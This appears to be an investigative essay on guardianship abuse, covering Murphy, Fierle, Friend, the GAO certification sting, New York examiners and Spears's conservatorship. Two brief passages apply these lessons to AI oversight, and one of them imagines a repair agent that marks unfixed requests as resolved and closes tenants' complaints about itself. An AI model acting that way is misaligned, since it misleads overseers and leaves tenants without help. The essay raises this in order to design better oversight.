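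One of these wards was Martin Chorost, a 63-year-old with diabetes and dementia who had more than $800,000 when Murphy became his guardian in late 2011. She hired Beacon to look after him around the clock. By the time he died in April 2019, she had moved $417,697 of his money to the company and separately collected tens of thousands of dollars in guardian's fees. Beacon then billed his estate for another $50,890.

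These sums don't prove that Murphy overcharged, since round-the-clock care is expensive from anyone and Chorost was very ill. But a ward with dementia depends on the guardian to notice when an agency sends bad aides, or too many of them, and to dispute the bill, and Murphy would have been disputing her own bill.

New York's guardianship statute therefore bars a guardian from providing health care, day care, educational or residential services to the ward, "whether direct or indirect". It makes an exception if the court finds that nobody else is "available or willing to act" as guardian or as provider. Rebekah Diller, a guardianship expert at Cardozo School of Law, told ProPublica that a judge had to make this finding formally before letting Murphy do both jobs. The reporters did not find one in Chorost's case, or in that of Thomas Burns, a 90-year-old pastor whose care Murphy had also assigned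 to Beacon.

Lee Mayersohn, a judge in Queens, handled both cases, and in each of them someone pointed out the conflict. In 2014, a lawyer for Burns's daughter wrote in a motion that "this dual interest is a conflict". In June 2015, the court examiner who reviewed Murphy's reports for the judge in Chorost's case wrote that Murphy's two roles created a potential conflict of interest. A court clerk underlined "conflict of interest" and drew a star in the margin.

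Mayersohn responded by ordering a health care provider to evaluate Beacon's services, and the evaluation found them "appropriate and beneficial". Murphy told the examiner that she checked industry rates by phone once a year and that Beacon's were reasonable. Neither response addressed the examiner's concern that Murphy should perhaps not be the one buying the services. A good agency with fair hourly rates can still supply more hours than the ward needs. After the 2015 conference about Beacon, Mayersohn appointed Murphy to 11 more guardianships.

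Gary Knobel, a judge in Nassau County, on Long Island, got a different result. In 2015 Murphy asked him to approve $20,656 for six weeks of Beacon aides for a blind 19-year-old with severe cognitive disabilities. He approved it, but added a sentence ordering her to disclose in any future request what she was earning from Beacon's services. Payments to Beacon then stopped. It is plausible that Murphy preferred losing one client to disclosing her earnings in a court file, though this is a single case and something else may have ended the payments. The order took Knobel almost no effort, but it had no effect outside his courtroom, and Murphy went on using Beacon in Queens for years.

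The statute also had a loophole for geriatric care managers, who assess an elderly ward's needs and can arrange services. New York does not license them, and no explicit conflict-of-interest rule applies to them. Judges sometimes gave Murphy this role while someone else served as guardian. Alvaro Guevara, a 74-year-old with about $305,000 left from a legal settlement, told Judge Bernice Siegal in 2015 that he needed "somebody who is honest". Murphy got the appointment and brought in Beacon, which received roughly $180,000 of his money. In early 2018, after one of Guevara's guardians objected to Beacon's advice, Siegal issued an order that listed the care manager as Beacon Eldercare, apparently no longer distinguishing between Murphy and the company.

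Murphy's career as a guardian ended over a different matter, the case of Theresa Hastings, a wealthy Manhattan ward whose late husband had owned four abandoned brownstones in Harlem. Judges let Murphy sell them even though she had not filed the required reports on Hastings's finances. According to the later ruling, she negotiated the price with a business associate of Beacon's, whose company bought the houses for about $3 million and resold them months later for nearly $8 million. He also lent Murphy $200,000 after the sale, which he said she never repaid. In July 2024, nine years after the examiner's note about Chorost, Justice Carol Sharpe ruled that Murphy had violated her duty to Hastings "in ways that shock the conscience", removed her from all her cases and barred her from serving as a guardian. In court records, Murphy denied any wrongdoing, and a lawyer who then represented her wrote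 that she had gained nothing from the case.

### Fierle and the hospital

AdventHealth, a hospital group in central Florida, sometimes had patients who could not make decisions and had no relatives it knew of who could decide for them. It asked a court to appoint a guardian for these patients, and in a number of cases it proposed Fierle. Spectrum News (2019) reported that she had about 450 wards in 13 counties by early July 2019.

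That month an AdventHealth lawyer told a judge that the hospital had been paying Fierle. Phil Diamond, Orange County's comptroller and independent auditor, then examined 6,936 documents the hospital produced under a court order. Spectrum News (2019) quotes his September report at length. Fierle had billed AdventHealth at least $3,956,325 for 682 patients between January 2009 and June 2019. Only 210 of those patients ever had a court-supervised guardianship. She billed nearly all of the money from 2014 onwards, and her annual billing tripled between 2014 and 2017, to about $901,000.

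Fierle did not report these payments to the courts. Orange County judges allowed guardians up to $65 an hour, while AdventHealth was paying her $130, according to News 6's *Embattled Orlando guardian didn't report $4 million billed to AdventHealth, report finds*. In some cases she collected from both the hospital and the ward. For work in May 2016, she billed the hospital $2,222.64 at $120 an hour, then gave the court an identical list of tasks and received approval to take $1,192.24 from the ward at $64 an hour. In October 2019, Spectrum News (2019) obtained a state document about an assisted living facility that had paid her more than $99,000, also without the court's knowledge.

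Fierle's petitions could also be misleading. In a case that began in October 2014, she described her previous association with the proposed ward as "none", although she had been invoicing the hospital for that patient since December 2011. A judge reading such a petition would have had no reason to suspect that the hospital was already paying the proposed guardian. The outside lawyer who handled AdventHealth's petitions for her appointment also represented her in other cases. AdventHealth told Spectrum News that it saw no conflict of interest in this arrangement.

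In September 2018, AdventHealth petitioned for Fierle to become the guardian of Steven Stryker, a man in his seventies who had trouble swallowing. The petition stated that his daughter's whereabouts were unknown. State investigators found her contact details in a document the hospital had on file, and also through a quick Google search. The hearing that gave Fierle full control of Stryker lasted less than three minutes, according to an audio recording obtained by Spectrum News (2020).

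Fierle signed a do-not-resuscitate order for Stryker, which directs medical staff not to try to revive a patient whose heart or breathing stops. At the time, a Florida guardian needed only a physician's signature for this, not a judge's approval, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *House of Representatives Staff Final Bill Analysis* (2020). A psychiatrist at the Tampa hospital where Stryker was a patient judged him able to decide that he wanted to live, and reported that he wanted to be resuscitated. According to state investigators cited by Spectrum News (2019), doctors there tried without success to get Fierle to drop the order the week before he died. The investigators also concluded that she had ordered his feeding tube capped against medical advice. Stryker choked to death on 13 May 2019, and because of the order nobody tried to save him.

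A judge removed Fierle from 98 cases that July, and she soon resigned from the rest. In February 2020 sheriff's deputies arrested her on charges of aggravated abuse and neglect of an elderly person (Florida Department of Law Enforcement, *Guardian Rebecca Fierle-Santoian arrested and charged*, 2020). Her trial ended in September 2022 with a hung jury (News 6, 2022). She then pleaded no contest to neglect and received four years' probation, according to ABC Action News. Her lawyer argued that some medical experts thought her decisions reasonable, and that Stryker had died under the care of doctors and nurses. Judge Samantha Ward rejected prison partly because Fierle had no criminal record, but said she had no business being anywhere near elderly wards (both arguments are in FOX 13's *Legal guardian who pled guilty in elderly man’s death sentenced*).

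The charges concerned Stryker's treatment, not the hospital's payments. It is unclear whether the payments influenced that treatment, since he died in a different hospital from the one that had asked for the guardianship. The payments may help explain how Fierle came to have so many wards.

Court staff could have spotted the payments earlier from signs listed in the Orange County Comptroller's *Audit of the Orange County Clerk of Court's Administration of the Guardianship* (2021). Fierle had never asked for a fee in 204 guardianships where she controlled the ward's property, while the guardian with the next most had 30 such cases. Some invoices in her files were addressed to a hospital, at almost double the approved rate. The clerks recorded the rate as a billing error but did not connect one error with the next. AdventHealth turned out to have paid her in 117 of the 204 cases.

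The clerks also told the auditors they knew of conflicts involving other guardians. One guardian had moved wards' assets into a trust run by a nonprofit that her husband directed. The clerks had not recorded these relationships where a judge would see them, and state law did not require them to. The Orange County Clerk of Courts, Tiffany Moore Russell, rejected several of the audit's findings and said her office complied with the statute.

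Florida tightened its law in 2020. Guardians now have to declare every payment they receive, from any source, for services to a ward, and they need a judge's permission for a do-not-resuscitate order. Judges must look into possible conflicts of interest before appointing a guardian. Professional guardians can no longer petition for their own appointment unless the proposed ward is a relative, but that would not have stopped AdventHealth from petitioning for Fierle. Guardians also declare their payments in the annual report, which comes after they have been appointed.

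### When everyone knows

Disclosure is easy to require, but an example from Ventura County, California, suggests it can be less effective than Knobel's order makes it look. Angelique Friend, a professional conservator there, often hired her husband, David Esquibias, as her lawyer, and hired his company, Townsgate In-Home Services, to look after the people whose money she managed. *She directed $2.7 million from her elderly clients to her husband’s company*, a 2026 investigation by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, traced the $2.7 million through six cases between 2019 and 2025. The couple often told the court about their connection to Townsgate, though the reporters found at least two cases in which Friend had not, and Judge Roger Lund approved the payments whether or not the connection had been disclosed.

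California's court rules require more than disclosure. A conservator should not hire relatives when reasonable alternatives exist, and if she does, the terms must serve the ward better than an independent provider's would. When one family complained in 2022, Lund replied that it was enough for Townsgate to charge market rates or slightly less. Murphy had defended Beacon in much the same way, and Lund's defense has the same weakness. Friend paid Townsgate about $25,000 a month to care for Mary Jane Vind at home, then moved her to a nursing home that cost $7,500. Friend had a financial interest in choosing home care because Townsgate was her husband's company, though home care may still have been the better choice for some wards. One son was happy that his mother had spent her last days in her own house.

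Lund did sometimes object in writing. In January 2024 he wrote in a tentative ruling that Friend had paid Townsgate at least $583,000 of Grace Brown's money without prior approval, and that he wanted to discuss making Friend repay it. He approved the charges after the hearing, for which no transcript exists.

In the autumn of 2025, weeks after CalMatters began asking questions, the presiding judge moved Lund to family court. His successor, Gilbert Romero, read the same rule differently. CalMatters (2026) reported that in March 2026 he ruled that Friend had broken court rules in three cases by hiring her husband as her lawyer at her clients' expense, and ordered her to stop using him and Townsgate. The Ventura County Superior Court's *In The Matter of Brenna Nichol Clark* (2026) gives his reasoning in one of the cases. Friend had disclosed the marriage but offered no evidence comparing her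 husband's terms with those of other lawyers. Romero also reopened $9,517.50 in fees that he had approved in January, but he had no power to revisit Lund's approvals.

Friend replied that she had disclosed these relationships from the outset, that the court had approved them, and that it was wrong to apply a new view retroactively. She has a point about fairness. It is also a reason for judges to be careful when they first hear of a conflict, because each approval makes the next objection harder to sustain.

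Disclosure gives a judge the chance to refuse, but it accomplishes little if the judge has no intention of refusing. In the two disclosure cases, the judges responded differently. Knobel demanded that each new request include Murphy's own earnings, so he would have had that figure in front of him when deciding whether to approve a payment. Lund knew about the marriage and treated a fair price as sufficient.

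### Why the warnings changed so little

New York City has just over a dozen judges for 17,411 people under guardianship, well over a thousand each. "The easiest way to reduce the workload is not to look for problems," Nina Kohn, a guardianship expert at Syracuse University, told ProPublica, adding that the second-easiest is to ignore the ones you see. New York also has too few court examiners, so many warnings arrive late. Chorost's examiner raised the problem while Chorost was still alive and had about half his money left, but had no power to stop the payments.

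A judge who takes such a warning seriously has to hold a hearing and perhaps remove the guardian and find a replacement, and few people will take on a difficult ward. Ignoring the warning takes no time. A lawyer who has represented some of Friend's clients suggested that relatives who complain can look like disappointed heirs. Families had complained for years and achieved almost nothing before Lund's move to family court, which followed a reporter's questions.

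Probate judges see the same few guardians and lawyers all the time, and this familiarity makes it even harder to object. Esquibias told Romero that colleagues from that courtroom had come to his wedding and that a retired judge had signed the marriage licence. It must be awkward to tell someone in that position that an arrangement everybody has known about for years is against the rules.

Outside regulators did not make up for this. California's Professional Fiduciaries Bureau, which licenses conservators, prohibits even apparent conflicts of interest but has reported no action against Friend over Townsgate. A bureau spokeswoman told CalMatters that the court was in a better position to judge a conservator's performance. Friend cited the bureau's yearly renewal of her licence as evidence that she had done nothing wrong. In Florida, private investigator Angela Woodhull said she had tried to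 alert state and federal investigators to Fierle years before Stryker died.

### Would strict rules drive guardians away?

Murphy's lawyer argued in 2020 that punishing her would have a "chilling effect" on other people's willingness to serve. Courts do struggle to find guardians, and Burns's case suggests the worry is reasonable. Murphy collected nearly $6,700 in guardian's fees from him over about two years, while Beacon received more than $120,000. If fees alone don't cover the work, a guardian who cannot also sell services to the ward may decline the appointment.

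But New York's rule already allows for scarcity. A judge who finds that no other guardian or agency is available can approve the arrangement. That finding would have been hard to make about home care in Queens, since Murphy's yearly calls to check rates imply that there were other agencies. The rule also still lets a guardian serve and collect fees, so it should mainly deter people who want the work for the referrals. Nobody seems to know how many guardians that describes.

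The objection is stronger against a ban on payments from hospitals, because someone has to pay for the guardian of a patient who has no money. Florida's public guardian offices had about $7 million for 2018–19, or roughly $1,800 for each of the 3,846 people they had served the year before. AdventHealth (2019) announced in November that it would no longer pay any guardian, conceded that it had been "too trusting of a flawed system", and called for more public guardians. Unless the state provides them, some patients will presumably wait in hospital for a guardian and never get one.

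Hospitals could instead pay into a common fund, with somebody else choosing the guardian. A guardian would then have no particular hospital to please.

### An AI overseer on the team's payroll

A company can put the named overseer of an AI agent in Fierle's position without intending to. Suppose a customer service department uses an agent to decide refund requests. The overseer works in that department, and its head sets the overseer's pay and writes the yearly appraisal. The department meets its targets only if the agent keeps running. If the overseer notices a run of odd refusals and pauses the agent to investigate, requests pile up and the department head is irritated. Letting the agent run causes the overseer no trouble that week, but customers who should have had refunds don't get them.

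An overseer who also built the agent, or persuaded the company to buy it, is in a position closer to Murphy's, because criticizing the agent would mean criticizing their own work or purchase.

Where the law lets the deployer choose the overseer, as the EU's AI Act does, the deployer could at least choose someone from outside the department. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because the same company still pays everyone. An outsider may also understand the agent less well. Knobel's approach would take less effort. Whenever the department wants to give the agent wider powers, it could disclose who appraises the overseer and which targets the overseer's pay depends on, and send the request to someone outside the department who can refuse it.

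That person would also have to address the objection that was raised. Mayersohn received a warning about Murphy's independence but ordered a review of the quality of Beacon's care. A company told that its overseer is not independent could similarly commission a test of the agent's accuracy, and the agent might well pass without the concern about the overseer being resolved.

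## Guardians nobody checked: the 2010 federal investigation and New York City

The examiner read Yvonne Murphy's reports and objected to her payments to her own company. But in many guardianships, nobody reads the guardian's reports, or somebody reads them years late, so a guardian can neglect or steal from a ward without having to justify it to a judge.

### Twenty closed cases

The chairman of the US Senate's committee on aging asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether abuse by guardians was widespread. GAO's *Guardianships* (2010) does not answer the question, because nobody kept the necessary records. Instead, investigators studied 20 cases of proven abuse and tried to get two fictitious people certified as guardians.

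For the case studies, the federal investigators searched for guardians whom a court or regulator had convicted or found liable in the previous 15 years. They favoured professional guardians, agencies with many wards, and relatives or others who had taken a lot of money. They also considered the number of victims, the location and whether federal money was involved. The 20 cases they chose came from 15 states and the District of Columbia.

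The guardians in these cases stole or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people, an average of about $34,000 each. Nearly half of the money came from two victims. An accountant in Colorado took $2 million from a 101-year-old woman, and a taxi driver in Missouri took more than $640,000 from a retired antiques dealer. The managers of an agency in Alaska took an estimated $454,000 from at least 78 wards, an average of less than $6,000 each.

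GAO warned readers not to project these results onto guardians in general. The investigators chose the 20 cases because they involved abuse, so the cases cannot show how common abuse is. They also cannot show whether the courts involved were more careless than others or just unluckier, because there was no matching set of honest guardians for comparison.

In 6 of the 20 cases, courts had failed to screen the guardian properly. An Iowa court appointed an accountant five years after the federal government had filed a $25,783 tax lien (a claim on property for unpaid tax) against him, and he later took $167,325 from two wards. A court in Washington state checked a guardian's criminal record but not her credit, and appointed her despite $87,000 in tax liens. The government filed another lien, for $31,000, a month later. GAO faulted the screening in only those 6 cases, so better background checks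 would presumably not have kept out most of the guardians it studied.

Failed oversight after the appointment was more common, occurring in 12 of the 20 cases. A conservator in Colorado filed no interim financial reports for three years. When the victim's family asked about this, the court's examiners said they lacked the time and knowledge to deal with the case. In California, two employees of a county public guardian's office stole more than $97,000 from 20 wards. The office was several years late with some of its accountings, and a court official admitted to the prosecutor that the court had too few staff to read them or even keep track of all its cases. Nobody audited the accounts of the office's hundreds of other clients to see whether the two had stolen from them as well.

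In 11 of the 20 cases, courts and federal agencies failed to tell each other what they knew. Agencies such as the Social Security Administration appoint a "representative payee", sometimes the guardian, to receive benefits for someone who cannot manage them. In the District of Columbia, a lawyer remained one ward's payee for four years after the court learned that the lawyer's secretary had been stealing from wards. In North Carolina, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended a guardian as payee because he had missed two annual accountings. It reinstated him once he sent them in and never told the local court. He eventually took $332,730 from the ward over 14 years. The missed accountings might have been a reason to look at the ward's money, but the department treated them only as missing paperwork.

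In the worst case, a Kansas social worker was guardian, therapist and landlord to the same woman. He and his wife physically and sexually abused the residents of their unlicensed group home for almost two decades. According to a federal court, he had never filed the accountings he owed. The authorities began to investigate after children on a school bus happened to see residents working naked on the couple's farm. The judge who sentenced the wife was convinced that the home would otherwise still have been in business.

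### Two applicants who did not exist

GAO's investigators gave one of their invented applicants $30,000 of debt, a repossessed car and a very low credit score of 528. They gave the other a dead person's Social Security number. One applicant falsely claimed a law degree, and the other claimed three years' experience at a guardianship firm that did not exist.

Thirteen states had a certification programme at the time. The investigators chose Illinois, Nevada, New York and North Carolina, and both applicants succeeded in all four.

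Illinois and Nevada relied on a national exam run by a private nonprofit, the Center for Guardianship Certification. The investigators studied for it and passed. A proctor looked at their forged driving licences and did not notice they were fake, and the center listed the applicants on its website as nationally certified guardians. Nevada required this certificate for private professional guardians, such as April Parks, who had three or more unrelated wards.

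New York required a seven-hour course with no test at the end, followed by a four-page form. The court administration did not use the Social Security numbers on the form to check anything. It put both applicants on its public list of people whom judges could appoint in up to five counties. In North Carolina, where certification was optional, the proctor of the state exam asked only one of the applicants for identification. Both passed and received badges two weeks later.

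None of the four programmes checked the applicants' credit, verified their Social Security numbers or confirmed their qualifications. The investigators had to learn guardianship law and ethics to pass the exams, but a thief could learn the same material.

The investigators looked for weak programmes. They avoided states with courses lasting several days and states that took fingerprints, partly because a fingerprint check might have exposed them. Their success is therefore little evidence about the other nine programmes. They also stopped at certification, so a judge might still have questioned them before giving them control of an estate. That seems a weak protection, though, because officials in Illinois and Nevada said that local courts did not generally run background checks. New York barred people with felony convictions from serving, but its courts relied on guardians to disclose their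 own convictions.

New York's screening had changed little by 2024, when ProPublica reported that the state required only a day-long course and, for private guardians, a statement that they had not been found in violation of criminal, civil or professional rules. Nonprofit organisations did not have to make that statement or prove that they were nonprofits. Pennsylvania went further, according to ProPublica, with a law that requires professional guardians to pass a certification exam. The exam should keep out people who know nothing about the job, but somebody still has to check who the candidates are.

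### New York City's examiners

New York lawmakers had tried to fix poor monitoring before. About thirty years ago, they passed the current guardianship statute, Article 81, after investigators found that guardians were abusing and defrauding wards. Within five years, judges had noticed that the law did not work for people with little money and no friends or relatives to help them. The profession calls these people "the unbefriended", and a committee of judges and lawyers has estimated that they make up about a fifth of the state's more than 28,000 wards. Private lawyers often refuse these cases because the work pays little or nothing, so judges depend on about a dozen organisations to take them.

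New York City has 157 court examiners for its 17,411 wards, about 111 wards each, and a dozen or so guardianship judges review the examiners' work. Before a small increase in 2019, examiners had gone 14 years without a raise, and ProPublica put their pay at a few hundred dollars a case per year. Examiners rarely, if ever, see wards in person, and a lawyer who spent a day visiting one would probably use up most of the year's fee for that case. There are also fewer clerks to pass the examiners' reports to the judges, because the state's courts laid off more than 400 people after budget cuts in 2011.

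Reviews can take years as a result. ProPublica reported that Article 81 gives guardians a deadline for filing their annual accounts but gives examiners none for reviewing them. But the statute's text, as published by the New York State Senate, calls for an annual examination within thirty days of the guardian's filing. If that deadline applies, examiners who take years are breaking a rule that hardly anyone seems to enforce.

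Guardians also file their reports late. Jean Callahan and Raquel Romanick, then at a Hunter College centre on ageing, checked how well guardians in 14 New York counties followed the reporting rules. Newsday's *Review of guardians finds financial reports lag* gives their results for Long Island. Guardians must file a first report within 90 days of their appointment. On average, this report was 111 days late in Nassau County and 162 days late in Suffolk County. The researchers found no accounting in 22 per cent of Nassau files and 29 per cent of Suffolk's. They could look only at unsealed cases, and compliance in sealed cases may be better or worse.

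The problem also predates Article 81. In the blog post *1987. 2001. 2004. 2024*, Kornicki (2026), a critic of the system, writes that the Associated Press's 1987 study found that New York guardians filed accountings once every 21 months on average, although the law required one a year.

### Judith Zbiegniewicz's decade as a ward

Judith Zbiegniewicz had no job and had depended on her father all her adult life. When he died suddenly, she inherited the family's house in Queens and discovered that he had taken out a reverse mortgage, a loan against the house, and that the debt was now more than $266,000. According to Pearson's *Bedbugs, Rats and No Heat*, somebody called the city and asked it to check on her while the house was in foreclosure. A psychiatric nurse practitioner diagnosed her with depression, anxiety and a dependent personality disorder. In January 2010 the city asked a judge to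 appoint a guardian for her finances and housing to help her stave off eviction, and the judge agreed.

For most of the next decade, her guardian was New York Guardianship Services, a Brooklyn company with about 400 wards. It called itself a nonprofit in court filings, but Pearson, a ProPublica reporter, found that neither the state nor the federal tax authority had registered it as one. At times it had more than 83 wards per staff member, while guardianship researchers treat anything above 20 as a warning sign. To save money, it hired workers in the Philippines to handle wards' insurance, banking and health care. One of them, a social worker, told ProPublica that she quit after six months because the job was unmanageable.

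The company placed Zbiegniewicz in a house in Queens with a partly collapsed roof, rats and bedbugs. The heating often failed, and she complained regularly to the company's caseworkers. On the night before Thanksgiving in 2018, when she was 65, she was wrapped in a blanket, typing another plea for heat. The company took a fee of $450 a month from her small income. It told the court that her living situation was "appropriate", although its internal records showed her complaints, according to ProPublica.

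Two examiners were responsible for checking these reports, but neither challenged the claim that Zbiegniewicz's housing was adequate (Pearson, 2024, *New York Trusted This Company to Care for the Sick and Elderly*). One filed no reviews for four years of the guardianship, during which she faced the threat of eviction. That examiner later said nothing in the finances had pointed to improper spending.

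Zbiegniewicz also tried to reach Lee Mayersohn, the judge who had handled two of Murphy's cases. She said his secretary referred her calls back to the company. She and her husband spent a night on the street, then moved into a city shelter, and eventually found an affordable home on their own while the company kept billing her.

She finally spoke to Mayersohn at a hearing in June 2024, after she had formally disputed the company's accounting and ProPublica had published her story. In August he ruled that the company had provided "minimal services, if any" for years and ordered it to repay $5,400 of its fees from January 2019 to July 2022 (Pearson, 2024, *Judge Orders Guardianship Firm to Return Thousands It Took From an Elderly*). At $450 a month, the fees for that period would have come to about $19,000, so the company seems to have kept most of the money. Mayersohn also told the bank that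 owned the house to pay $5,000 it already owed her under a housing court settlement. The couple received nearly $13,000 in total, according to ProPublica's timeline for its series, *The Unbefriended* (2024).

Sam Blau, who runs the company with his brother, called the reporting misguided and inaccurate but did not specify any errors. He declined to discuss individual wards. Mayersohn's ruling supports Zbiegniewicz's account of at least the later years. ProPublica found more than a dozen other wards whose needs the company failed to meet, including a man it kept collecting fees from after he left the country and then after he died. These cases do not establish how the company treated the rest of its 400 or so wards.

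### Only the guardian's paperwork reached the judge

The examiner who saw nothing improper in the finances may have been right about them. An accounting records what a guardian spends, and a monthly fee looks the same whether or not the ward has heat. The company's description of her housing needed checking, and the examiners had no other source of information about it. One visit in winter would have shown whether the description was accurate, and a phone call to Zbiegniewicz, who had been complaining for years, might have done the same.

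Other evidence existed in places where the examiners did not look. The company had her emails, and the housing court had a case about the house. As in the 11 federal cases, one public body held information that another needed, and nobody was responsible for passing it on.

Sending her calls back to the company made this worse. The secretary may have had an ordinary reason, since a judge should not take private calls about a pending case and a guardian is supposed to deal with a ward's housing. But when the complaint is about the guardian, this procedure lets the guardian control whether the judge hears it.

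Blau's main defence was that the company was "accountable to the Court" and that examiners scrutinised its reports and would raise any issues. He was describing how the system is supposed to work. In Zbiegniewicz's case, though, the examiners had relied on the company's own reports and raised no issues, and the company was now citing their silence as a sign that those reports were sound. An outsider could easily have mistaken the company and the examiners for two independent sources that agreed.

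ProPublica reported that elsewhere in New York, one ward died without her guardian noticing, and a utility worker eventually found her body.

### What New York has done since

New York's courts responded in autumn 2024 by creating two posts, a special counsel for guardianship and a statewide coordinating judge. A spokesperson said the counsel would focus on reform (quoted in Pearson, 2024, *Courts Appoint Special Counsel to Oversee Reform of New York's Troubled Guardianship*). In January 2025 ProPublica reported that Attorney General Letitia James was investigating about half a dozen guardianship organisations, including New York Guardianship Services.

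In a similar case a decade earlier, her office found that a nonprofit called Integral Guardianship Services had improperly lent its top officials hundreds of thousands of dollars while wards stayed in nursing homes unnecessarily. Integral repaid the loans, agreed to reforms and brought in a management consultant. A few years later it closed, stranding hundreds of wards, and other organisations took over their cases. Blau, Integral's former director of judicial compliance, had helped to found one of them, New York Guardianship Services. The attorney general's lawsuit had not named him. The earlier investigation recovered money, but the courts still needed somebody to take the same poor clients for very little pay, and they still had too few examiners to monitor those guardians.

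Most proposals since then have been about paying for guardians. Guardianship Access New York, a coalition of nonprofits, wants $15 million a year to serve 1,500 people, or $10,000 each. That would cover roughly a quarter of the state's unbefriended wards, whom the court committee estimates at more than 5,000. The same committee proposed a public guardian for the whole group, at $72 million a year. According to ProPublica, it also wanted better pay for examiners, the proposal most relevant to cases like Zbiegniewicz's. Better-funded guardians would probably neglect fewer people, but someone would still have to detect the remaining neglect. Public guardians also need oversight, since the two thieves in GAO's California case worked for one.

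In June 2025 a task force appointed by Governor Kathy Hochul recommended spending at least $15 million a year and setting up state-level oversight. Guardianship Access New York noted that the task force had rated the proposal "high" for both feasibility and impact. Hochul's spokesperson would not tell ProPublica whether she planned to adopt it.

Her budget proposal for the following year contained no money for guardianship services. Kimberly George, who runs Project Guardianship, a nonprofit that would benefit from the funding, objected in February in *Testimony for the 2026 Joint Legislative Budget Hearing* (2026). She argued that nonprofit guardians save the state far more than they cost by keeping people out of institutions. The legislature then added $1.1 million for Project Guardianship, according to the New York State Senate's *SFY 2026-27 Adopted Budget Report*. The Senate's *FY 2026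 Adopted Budget Report* (2025) shows the same amount a year earlier, for a guardianship hotline. That amount is less than $40 for each person under guardianship in the state.

The Good Guardianship Act, a bill introduced in January 2026, would create the statewide network of nonprofit guardians and set standards for training and conduct. The latest action on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *S 8654* (2026), is from 27 May, when senators amended the bill and sent it back to the Finance Committee. George warned that courts and guardians would be unable to carry out the standards without steady funding, and Article 81 is good evidence for her view.

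### Checking before anyone complains

Zbiegniewicz complained for years, but many wards can't complain because they have dementia or don't know whom to ask. A court that waits for complaints will therefore miss the people who most need its oversight. Some courts have tried other ways of finding problems.

The most direct way to check on a guardian is to send somebody. In Davidson County, Tennessee, which includes Nashville, social services workers visit wards, read their medical records and interview guardians and doctors. This takes far more time per ward than reading a form. A court short of staff could perhaps visit a random selection of wards each year, so that any guardian might be checked.

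Central audits of accounts are cheaper. The three employees of the Texas compliance project went through more than 27,000 files, while New York City has 157 examiners for far fewer wards and still falls years behind. The comparison is unfair to the examiners, since much of the Texas work was checking whether reports and receipts existed, and New York expects an examiner to assess a ward's care every year. But it suggests that a small central team could at least find out quickly which reports are missing. Such a team would have noticed that Zbiegniewicz's file had gone four years without a review, though it probably would not have found out about the rats.

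Reviewers in the Texas audit found unauthorised withdrawals, but only a judge can remove a guardian or order repayment. The share of files with problems doesn't measure how many wards got their money back.

Pennsylvania's courts have a tracking system that alerts them when a guardian appears in another case. This helps because a judge who knows only one case cannot tell that the same guardian is in trouble in another county.

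One of GAO's cases shows what can happen without such a link. In December 1996 an Alaska court sent a visitor to examine how a guardianship company had handled the money of a veteran with schizophrenia, whose $90,000 inheritance had gone within about three years. The visitor found that the company had bought him mental health support at a rate 1,500 per cent higher than necessary, and that several employees had charged for the same service. The check uncovered the problem, but only after the money had gone. The court moved the veteran to a new company, which former employees of the old one had set up, and later to a state agency. But the old company still had other wards, and its managers took the estimated $454,000 from them between about 1998 and 2002. A warning attached to the company's name as well as the veteran's file might have protected those wards.

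An alert might also have achieved nothing. The Washington guardian with the tax liens failed to visit one ward for nearly eight months, and in another case ran up $20,000 in legal fees by filing motions that went against the ward's written wishes. She received disciplinary letters for both, so the people responsible for discipline already knew what she had done, but she still had 86 wards in 2010.

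Whether Pennsylvania's alerts protect anyone therefore depends on what judges do after receiving them. Counting the hearings, removals and repayments that followed, and checking a sample of the alerts that judges dismissed, would be more useful than counting the alerts sent, because that number rises whether or not anyone opens them. A court could also require the judge or a named official to record a response to each alert within a fixed time. The record would show which alerts had received no decision, though it would not guarantee good decisions.

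### A log that nobody independent reads

Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to handle repair requests. A tenant reports that the heating has failed. The agent emails a contractor, records the email and marks the request as resolved. The contractor never comes. The overseer sees a weekly summary that lists 97 per cent of requests as resolved, and has no obvious reason to worry.

The log in this example is accurate, since the agent did send the email. Reading it more closely would not help much, just as a closer reading of Zbiegniewicz's accounts would not have revealed a cold house. The overseer has to compare some entries with information that did not come from the agent, for example by phoning ten tenants whose requests the agent has closed or by checking the contractor's invoices.

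The tenant may also complain, but if the landlord's only contact address leads to the same agent, the complaint goes to the party it is about, as Zbiegniewicz's phone calls did. The agent may answer politely, point to the email it sent and close the complaint too. A complaint about an agent should reach a person without the agent deciding whether to pass it on.

Deployers have an advantage over New York's courts. Software can read every line of a log on the day the agent writes it, so reviews need not fall years behind for lack of examiners. But a program that reads the same log as the human overseer will see the same resolved requests, and agreement between the two may reassure people more than it should. That would be the AI version of Blau's argument about the examiners.

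If the overseer finds a tenant without heat, fixing only that boiler would repeat the Alaska court's mistake. The agent has probably handled other requests the same way, and any copies of it in other buildings are likely to share the fault. The overseer needs the authority to reopen all of those requests and to stop the agent from closing new ones in the meantime. With a register listing a human sponsor for every agent, tenants would know whom to blame, but New York's public list included two certified guardians who did not exist. Someone would still have to phone tenants to check on their requests.

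## Britney Spears's conservatorship and the difficulty of ending a guardianship

When a court removes a bad guardian, it normally appoints another one, so the guardianship continues. Britney Spears, the American pop singer, spent nearly 14 years under a conservatorship in California. Her lawyer told a judge in 2014 that she wanted it to end, but it lasted until November 2021. Few wards have her money or career, so her case is a poor guide to what usually happens. But journalists later obtained many of the confidential court records, which makes the case useful for seeing what can keep an order in place other than the ward's condition.

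### From 2008 to 2021

In early 2008, Spears was 26 and in a custody dispute over her two small sons. After she had been through two involuntary psychiatric holds, her father, James Spears, asked a Los Angeles court for a temporary conservatorship. A lawyer she consulted at the time said she did not want her father in charge, according to a New York Times investigation also carried by the Las Vegas Sun. Judge Reva Goetz found Spears incapable of hiring her own lawyer and appointed Samuel Ingham to represent her. In February, Goetz gave James Spears broad control over his daughter's daily life and, with a co-conservator, her money. The court later made the order permanent. Moradi and Perovic's *Britney Spears and Systemic Reform* describes the conservatorship as a temporary measure that lasted more than thirteen years.

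Spears soon went back to work, and within a year she had released a number one album, appeared on national television and prepared a tour of almost 100 shows. A later residency in Las Vegas ran to nearly 250 performances and earned a reported $138 million. She told a court investigator that during this period she had an allowance of $2,000 a week and could not make friends without her father's approval. She also wanted to restain her kitchen cabinets, but he forbade it because of the cost.

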